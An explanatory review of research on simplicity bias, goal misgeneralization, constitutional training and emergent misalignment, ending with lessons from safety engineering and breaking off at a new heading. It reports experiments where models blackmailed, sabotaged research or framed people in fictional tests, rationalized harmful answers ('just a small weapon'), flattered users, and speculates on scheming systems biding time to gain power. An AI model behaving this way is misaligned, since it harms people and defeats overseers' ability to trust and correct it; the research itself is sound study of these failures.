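Varying the coin's position during training helped a lot. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes, where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

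The CoinRun researchers suggested simplicity as one cause, but they didn't measure how simple either goal was for the network. They also suggested that a proxy might be easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The agent encountered keys more often than rewards, so frequency could explain its behavior just as well as simplicity could.

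It can also be hard to tell in advance which rule is simpler for a network. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Perhaps colour is simpler than shape for that kind of network, but nobody could have predicted this from the words "yellow" and "line".

### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which rule a network will learn. Suppose two people have the same photographs of birds, but only one of them knows which are water birds. That person could send the other a rule for guessing the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to get every label right. The cost of the message is:

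total bits = bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits per label, given the rule

*N* is the number of photographs. The sender describes the rule only once, but the second cost grows with every photograph. According to the theory, a network learns whichever rule makes the total smallest. Here are some invented figures:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 photos | Total for 10,000 | Total for 200,000 |
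|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there water in the background? | 100 | 0.8 | 900 | 8,100 | 160,100 |
| What shape is the bird? | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 41,000 |
| What shape is it, and which camera took the photo? | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 30,000 |

With 1,000 photographs, the network learns the background rule, which fails for a duck on a lawn. With 10,000, it learns the shape rule, which will also work on photographs taken elsewhere. With 200,000, it learns the quirks of particular cameras and may do badly on photographs from a new one. So adding data makes the network more reliable in new settings at first, then less reliable.

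Marty and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a "watermark" of black and white dots down the right-hand edge. In one group of images, red meant 5 or more and green meant less than 5, and in the other group the colours were reversed.

In one version, three-quarters of the images came from the first group and there was no useful watermark. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, and shape always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

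In the other version, the groups were the same size, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before they coloured the digits, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. But the watermark identified the group, and within each group colour predicted the label without error, so a network could label every digit correctly if it memorised all 100 watermarks. As training data increased, reliance on shape rose at first and then fell as networks learned the watermarks. Those networks' predictions would become unreliable if the watermarks changed.

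To estimate the length of a rule, the researchers trained networks on larger and larger sets of images in which only one clue was informative. They then added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had learned the clue. By this measure, a rule is "simple" if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so it is hardly surprising that the networks learned simple rules first. It is more impressive that the theory predicted how much data the networks would need to switch from one clue to another. Across many versions of the task, the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

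### When more data helps

In the compression theory, a network gives up a shortcut when *N* exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the better rule, divided by the bits that rule saves per label. For the first two rules in the table, this is 900 divided by 0.6, or 1,500 photographs. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more watermarks to memorise.

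If the shortcut fits the training data perfectly, the better rule can't fit it any better, so more data of the same kind won't cause a switch. The same reasoning seems to apply to the CoinRun agent, although it wasn't predicting labels. Another million levels with the coin at the end would not have favored looking for the coin over going right. The researchers also moved the coin in 2% of the levels, which makes "go right" fail occasionally, and over 100,000 levels those failures add up.

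The theory fits some experiments less well. In the 2020 study, networks kept using a feature that was right 95% of the time even though perfect ones were available. An ideal compressor would have switched given enough data, so the training set may have been too small. But the networks had also apparently memorised most of the exceptions, which would leave them little to gain from a better rule. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data and only about 95% on new data.

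### Simple policies in reinforcement learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) apply a similar trade-off to agents that learn from reward. They measure a policy's failure by its regret, which is the best possible expected reward minus the policy's own expected reward. They study an idealised learner that starts by giving some probability to every setting of a network's parameters. After *n* episodes, it multiplies each setting's initial probability by *e* to the power of minus *n* times the setting's estimated regret. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

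The policy with the lowest regret may not have the highest probability, because probability also depends on how many parameter settings produce nearly the same policy. If a mediocre policy works with roughly set parameters and an excellent one needs very precise settings, the mediocre one starts with a far larger share of the probability. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters that halve the remaining error, so a low λ means a simple policy.

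Elliott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for large *n*, a policy's share of the posterior depends mainly on this quantity, called the free energy:

*F* ≈ *nG* + λ ln *n*

*G* is the policy's estimated regret, and a lower *F* means a larger share. The regret term grows in proportion to *n*, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to ln *n*. A simpler policy with higher regret therefore gets the larger share as long as its λ is lower by more than *n*/ln *n* times the difference in regret.

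Suppose a simple policy has 0.1 more regret than a better one, and its λ is lower by 100. After 1,000 episodes, the simple policy's extra regret adds 100 to its free energy, while the better policy's extra complexity adds 691, so the posterior favours the simple policy. After 20,000 episodes, these amounts are 2,000 and 990, so the posterior favours the better policy. The switch happens at about 9,100 episodes.

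The formula describes an ideal learner, and nobody has proved that ordinary training behaves in the same way. Elliott and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern by training a network to guide a mouse to some cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Learning typically went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse did | Average estimate of λ over 25 runs |
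|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was | 28 |
| 2 | Headed for the top left corner, going through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed almost level within each stage. Between stages, it fell quickly and the complexity estimate jumped. The theory predicts this pattern, but for these 25 runs the researchers chose the settings that most often produced both jumps. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the second stage.

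If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have competently pursued the wrong goal. In this experiment, further training corrected the mistake because the cheese was often away from the corner. When the cheese was always in the corner, the mouse learned only to go there. Elliott and colleagues also speculate, but didn't test, that an agent trained on many tasks might learn to gather resources in all of them because that is simpler than learning a separate policy for each.

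Developers may be able to change which rule is simplest. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained networks to recognise correctly matched brackets. A network could check that the brackets were properly nested, or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers for a sequence such as ")(". According to the theory, λ alone then determines which rule a network learns, and λ depends on the data. Wang and Murfet changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule by giving more or less weight to particular training examples.

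### When the intended behaviour is the simplest fit

So far the simple rule has mostly been the wrong one, but a bias toward simple rules might also correct people's mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Suppose people who rate a chatbot's answers usually reward honesty but sometimes make mistakes. To fit every rating, the chatbot would have to learn honesty plus a long list of exceptions. A language model trained on a great deal of text already has a concept of honesty, so "be honest" may be a much shorter rule that fits most of the ratings. In the terms of the compression theory, earlier training has already supplied most of the information needed to describe that rule.

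Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The strong model corrected some of the weaker model's errors without being given the right answers. It did so more reliably if the researchers had first trained it on unlabeled material related to the task. This would be expected if familiarity with the task makes the intended rule simpler. However, the strong model also copied some of the weaker model's errors.

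The errors a model copies from its raters are likely to be the systematic ones. A bias towards simple rules won't correct for raters who reward agreement, just as it won't for raters who always prefer longer answers. Harris and colleagues propose telling the model about the raters' faults. During training, each example comes with a description of the person or system judging it. In use, the model receives a description of an ideal judge instead.

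To test this method, the researchers rewarded a small language model for assessing users' answers to one-digit sums. Saying that a wrong answer was wrong earned 1 point. Approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the model's judge was, so at the middle of that range both responses earned the same. After training, the researchers told the model that the judge wasn't suggestible at all, which was outside the range it had seen.

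| Training | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row don't show how widely the runs varied. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

A second experiment trained a model on political writing with four known slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then asked it for unbiased writing. Given correct descriptions of the slants, the model produced answers that an automated grader judged even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without them. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions only partly offset the drop, although it had also refused more requests then. Unbiased writing lies between the slants the model had seen, so this was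 probably an easier test than asking for a judge better than any in the training data.

The experiments support the practical claim that labelling systematic errors can help a model avoid them. Neither measured how simple the competing rules were, so they don't show that the intended behaviour is usually the simplest fit. It isn't when the feedback rewards something simpler, as in the shuffled and unlabelled runs.

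### Consistent errors and scattered ones

All these experiments ask which single rule a system has learned. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's failure comes from consistently following a wrong rule at all. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers the question 30 times. If it answers B every time, its error is all bias. If its answer changes nearly every time, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. An incoherence of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

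The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would act in situations relevant to safety. On all of them, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the *same* question or repair. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

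As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but stayed as scattered or became more so on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

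In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues write that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics object to the step from the measurements to that forecast. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the Anthropic paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model can become more reliable and, in the technical sense, more incoherent at the same time. Suppose its error falls from 50 units, of which 10 are variance, to 5 units, of which 4 are variance. Its error is a tenth of what it was, but its incoherence has risen from 20% to 80%. This also answers a commenter on the same post who asked how agents could be getting more incoherent when developers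 are getting them to work coherently for longer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length doesn't settle the conclusion. One difficulty is that a confused model may both reason for longer and give scattered answers, in which case long reasoning wouldn't cause the scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

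Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied to a critic who asked whether it would be reassuring if a model had a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. He thought that would be a much better position, and he expects measured trends in errors to predict the failures of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. That expectation is reasonable for the kinds of errors measured. But the tests had known right answers, and a model that gives scattered answers to hard science questions could still pursue a goal consistently. A scheming system, for example, might make ordinary mistakes in its work while waiting for a chance to gain power.

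The results give a reason to be careful about describing an AI as pursuing one simple goal. Even the agent in CoinRun didn't quite fit that description. One part of it chose its actions, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent had been trying to reach the place that its own estimates rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times. "It wants to reach the end" had predicted its behaviour well in ordinary levels, but in the new ones its actions no longer matched its reward estimates.

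A system without one stable goal is less likely to carry out a long plan against its users, but it can still do damage, and its failures are harder to foresee. Scattered errors also don't make a badly chosen objective safe. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded. They worry that when the specified objective is wrong, models will make fewer errors of other kinds as they improve, and so will pursue the wrong objective consistently.

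## Experiments on training language models with one principle or one narrow task

A short instruction can draw on what a large language model has already learned about people's values. When researchers trained such models on a single broad principle, the models' behaviour improved well beyond the training examples. Researchers have also fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small set of examples) to show a single bad habit, such as writing insecure code. This made the models' behaviour worse, again well beyond the examples.

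### One principle or twenty

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic compared a general principle with a list of specific ones. They used a language model in place of human raters. The model received a question, two possible answers and a written principle, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained reward models on many thousands of these choices, then used the reward models to train chatbots.

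The specific list had four principles against each of five traits: saying that it wants power, saying that it wants to survive, saying that it wants to copy itself, being keen on risk, and insisting on an identity of its own. The general principle was nine sentences that roughly meant "do what's best for humanity"; one was a question about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. In the fairest comparison, both reward models learned from the same questions and answers, and only the principles differed.

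The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones at penalising some of the traits. It did worst on identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because a chatbot's identity is only weakly connected to the good of humanity. But it was better than the specific list at identifying ordinary harmful answers, which neither set of principles mentioned. With a broader set of questions, it outperformed a reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness.

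The chatbots gave similar results. A chatbot trained on the general principle and human ratings of helpfulness was almost as harmless as one trained on principles that targeted ordinary harms, and it expressed much less interest in power and survival. A chatbot trained without the helpfulness ratings became evasive after about 250 steps. If a short principle and a longer list produce about equally harmless chatbots, the length of a chatbot's principles is little evidence for or against its safety.

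These tests mostly measured what the chatbots said about themselves, and a chatbot that denies wanting power might still take it given the chance. On one questionnaire, the chatbots trained on the general principle answered "No" to almost every statement, including harmless ones about politics and religion, because they had learned to express no preferences.

The general principle also worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. A sentence about the good of humanity contains few details, so the model has to supply the rest. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem" because the model's interpretation will depend on its training text and will probably vary by language and era. They also warn that a model trained this way can fail in unpredictable ways. Reading the principle doesn't show people how the model interprets it, which matters more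 than the wording.

### Replacing principles with reasons

Few researchers since then have tried using only one principle. *C3AI* (2025) shortened Anthropic's list of 58 principles to 15 before training a model on them. Anthropic instead lengthened its guidance. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, its main family of models, is 20,000 words long, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about how the company uses the document in training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

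Anthropic's new constitution for Claude replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wrote that it expects the explanations to make good values more likely to develop during training. It kept some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution's view that rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt to new ones.

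The constitution also warns that training on a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than intended. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The company is also wary of training a model only to conform to an outside authority, since a model that rejected the authority would have no other reason to behave well. The same objection applies to Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

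These are a developer's reasons for a decision and could be wrong, but Anthropic has tested part of the reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in one of these ways 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice reduced the rate to about 3%.

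A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked equally well with far less text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of conduct than models trained on situations like those in the original test. But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. The experiment therefore supports training on good explanations, but doesn't show that a long constitution is safer than a short one.

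Giving a model reasons for its rules brought little benefit in an experiment published in November 2026. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They used three versions of a constitution. The first contained only the rules. The second added that the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America, which made it the most elegant of the three in the philosophers' sense.

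The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitutions. By 120 steps, the rates were similar. Which constitution a model had learned also made little difference. In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

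So a single underlying value did not protect the rules derived from it. But the value was odd. The constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A more natural reason might have protected the rules better.

### A short goal and a long charter

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing a simple goal with a complicated one. Its models chose which crew to send on a fictional trading voyage. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive.

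These figures are for their largest model, tested on voyages where profit and the charter required different crews:

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it when 2% of examples opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-clause charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

A few contrary examples weakened both motives, but they weakened the charter motive more. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, models that answered without reasoning first came to favour profit by a small majority, whichever documents they had seen. This would be expected if training favours "hire the cheapest" over the charter's seven clauses because it is simpler. However, Baines and colleagues didn't measure how simple either motive was, and there are other possible explanations. For instance, every question included the crews' prices, so a model could easily learn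 to use them.

The charter-trained models' answers about the charter were much the same whether or not the models still followed it. Stating a rule without demonstrating it also taught it only weakly. When the training examples demonstrated five of the clauses, documents stating the rules raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. A developer who writes a long list of rules can't assume that a model will learn the ones its training examples don't demonstrate.

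### One bad habit that spreads

In 2025, Betley and co-authors found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

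Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model in that study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and co-authors had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the behaviour was. In a control experiment, users said they needed the same flawed code for a computer security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model must therefore have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

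*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with bad code and also found it after training on incorrect advice in other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

One explanation is that a general change of character is easier to learn than a conditional one. If a model trains on bad medical advice, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" fit the examples equally well. The second adds a condition that doesn't improve the fit. By the reasoning of Marty and colleagues' compression theory, the model should learn the first.

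The general change may be especially easy to learn because the model has already learned about reckless and malicious people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Under this model, insecure code in the later training data is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names made it write as if it lived in the 19th century in other contexts too.

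Soligo and co-authors tested the explanation most directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Ease of learning is a kind of simplicity, though not the same as having a short description in English.

### How reliable the effect is

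Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. If the general change were easier for every model to learn, emergent misalignment should be more common than this. Perhaps only large models have a concept of a malicious assistant that training can easily pick out, but the study didn't test this.

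Its results on timing also complicate the explanation. If the general change were simply easier, one might expect it to come first, but on average the affected models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their other answers became measurably worse. Nadaf did find an early sign of the general change in a smaller model. The first step of training on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable, slightly more so than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. A tendency could therefore start immediately but take many steps to show up in what the model writes. But in that smaller model's finished answers, training on the teaching material produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on the insecure code, rather than fewer as expected.

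Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, call the effect brittle. They fine-tuned one 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure it, and the model stayed well behaved even after the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

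This is a stronger criticism of claims about how easily models recover than of the original effect, which the researchers reproduced. They measured the share of misaligned answers and how far the model's parameters moved, neither of which measures simplicity. Their result shows that a change in an irrelevant feature such as length can be mistaken for a change of character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and says that the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely is still contested.

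### Whether the model's character really changes

Nadaf searched a model's internal activity for something like a character. The model processed the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in activity between the two descriptions was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked that pattern of activity during fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

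That is good evidence that the pattern is involved, but blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern makes a narrow lesson spread. Nadaf also found that dividing the same number of bad examples among four subjects produced more general misalignment than the sum of the subjects' separate effects would predict. This fits the argument from simplicity, since one general rule replaces four separate exceptions.

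Another of Nadaf's tests bears more directly on simplicity. It measured how much the model's fit to its earlier training worsened as its parameters moved in directions associated with character. If the fit barely changed, the parameters could drift in those directions almost freely, and in Elliott and colleagues' theory of learning, this kind of freedom makes a solution simple. But the fit worsened about seven times as steeply in those directions as in random ones. This counts against free drift as an explanation of why the model's character is easy to change. However, Nadaf measured the model only around its starting point, and didn't compare the complexity of a general change with that of a conditional one.

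Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They used the original model's representations to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to more similar questions, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance from the training examples and harmfulness. This pattern did not appear when they told a model to play an evil character. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

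These results suggest that the model learns something between the two rules in the simplicity argument. It behaves badly only when a question resembles its training examples closely enough, which includes some questions outside medicine. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance but didn't examine which rule was simplest.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model the narrow habit without the broad one. They trained a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for speeding up and slowing down its learning. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved much better in general. We would expect this result if the conditional solution were hard to reach, though all the runs may have ended up with the same solution. The study also found that the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how harmful the fine-tuned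 model's answer would be. It measured how well models fitted the examples and how they behaved, but not the complexity of what they had learned.

### Predicting how far a habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to show a habit only under a certcondition, if that condition is distinctive enough. They fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each model learned one of four habits, including flattering users and mentioning goblins. They then tested whether the habit persisted under other prompts.

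The habits stayed narrower when the training prompt gave the model a character further from its usual one. The correlation was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for another. When the researchers reduced that distance by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt much as it did by default, flattery it then learned under that prompt spread far more widely. The gap between the rate of flattery under that prompt and the average rate under other prompts shrank from 26 percentage points to about 6.

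Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between characters, not simplicity. Simplicity could explain their findings, because an unusual prompt gives the model a ready-made condition, and "flatter people when playing this character" may then be only slightly more complex to represent than "flatter people". The findings could also be explained by habits spreading between similar situations, regardless of how complex those habits are to represent.

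Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried to predict the spread from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, then measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates were related by a formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

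Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope, β, shows how strongly the behaviour carries over. If α is -0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be about 54%.

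For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. In models left out of the fit, the line predicted flattery well and unsafe answers less well. Training only the last few layers of a network made unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects when its rate in the training subject was the same, but made little difference to the spread of flattery.

The experiments weren't designed to measure simplicity either, but two of their settings bear on it. One limited fine-tuning to changes that could be described with fewer numbers, and the other penalised large parameters. Both are common ways to keep what a network learns simple. If bad habits spread because the general version is simpler, strengthening these constraints should make the habits spread further for the same rate in the training subject. In the model examined most closely, neither setting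 changed the slope for unsafe behaviour by more than 0.13. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a different kind of simplicity may determine what a network learns. It does suggest that developers who want to contain a bad habit will benefit more from choosing which layers to train than from adjusting those two settings.

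## Experience from safety engineering and from deployed AI

Engineers have long recommended simple designs for safety. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for software that prevents unauthorized access to files. One is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible.

Their reason is that faults in this kind of software don't show up in normal use. People complain when a payroll program prints the wrong salary, but a fault that lets any clerk open the director's files may go unnoticed for years, because clerks don't normally try to open them. To find such a fault, someone has to read the code line by line, which people can only do well when the code is short.

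Flexible rules make the inspection harder. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could read a certain file. The inspector has to check whether O'Hara has permission, can change the list of people who have permission, can change who controls that list, and so on. If nobody could change the permissions, the first check would be enough.

This is probably the strongest case for simplicity in engineering, and it applies directly to parts of an AI system. An off switch, or a program that limits which files an agent can open, should be small enough for people to read in full. A flaw in an objective can also stay hidden in normal use, so being able to read the whole objective has some value. But an inspector can check access-control code against a known purpose, keeping unauthorised people out, whereas a reward function has to be checked against what people want, which usually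 nobody has written down.

Another of the eight principles shows that two equally simple designs can differ in safety. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. Suppose one agent may open only three listed folders, and another may open any folder except three listed ones. If the designers leave a folder off the first agent's list, the agent can't do part of its job and somebody fixes the list. If they leave one off the second agent's list, the agent can read something private, and they may never find out.

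### Accidents in complicated systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about whole industries after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." Perrow blamed the interactive complexity and tight coupling of such plants. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow concluded that systems with both features will eventually have accidents, however careful their operators are.

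Perrow also argued that backup devices can make a system less safe, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers decided to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted this backup, but both seals failed.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complex systems are harder to analyse, test and manage in a crisis. Their main criticism is that accident rates don't fit his classification of industries. Perrow counted aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on his scale but has always been dangerous.

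Leveson and colleagues trace the mismatch partly to vague definitions. Perrow admitted in a footnote that his judgements of how tightly coupled an industry was might have come from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the theory would partly be using accident rates to explain accident rates. They also point out that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

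Perrow's scale also leaves out how much harm a system could do. A teddy-bear factory can be as complex as a chemical plant, but it has no toxic gas to release. Leveson and colleagues say that the most effective safety measures often remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one. Some of these measures also simplify the system, but replacing a toxic material would make a factory safer even if the new process had more steps.

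Researchers can study complexity more directly in software, because they can count it. A common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, which increase whenever the program branches. But long programs have both more paths and more lines that could contain mistakes, so it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of length.

Suppose one program has 1,000 lines, 100 routes and 5 faults, and another has 10,000 lines, 1,000 routes and 50 faults. Complexity predicts faults perfectly here, but so does length, and both programs have one fault per 200 lines. A researcher would have to compare programs of the same length to find out whether complexity itself causes faults. Even a real advantage for short programs would be weak evidence about objectives, since the shorter program may have fewer faults only because it does less.

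### Reliable machines with the wrong instructions

All of this evidence is about mechanisms, and a mechanism can work perfectly while doing the wrong thing. Leveson and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, the absence of unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a chemical plant can run without ever breaking down and still poison its neighbours.

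The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though its legs, software and engines all did what their specifications required. The software was supposed to shut down the engines once signals from the landing legs showed that the spacecraft had touched down. But the legs also produced signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers would expect. The software treated those signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

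In AI terms, the leg signal was a proxy for having landed, and the rule that used it was short. A slightly longer rule that ignored any signal produced as the legs unfolded would have been safer. Simpler software would have been easier to check against the rule, but the crash happened because the software followed the rule.

Leveson and colleagues also distinguish a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry it out. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. The quickest way to shorten a description of what the plant should do is to leave out the constraints. Economy of mechanism does not justify leaving them out, because it is advice about how to build something once people have decided what it should do.

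### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

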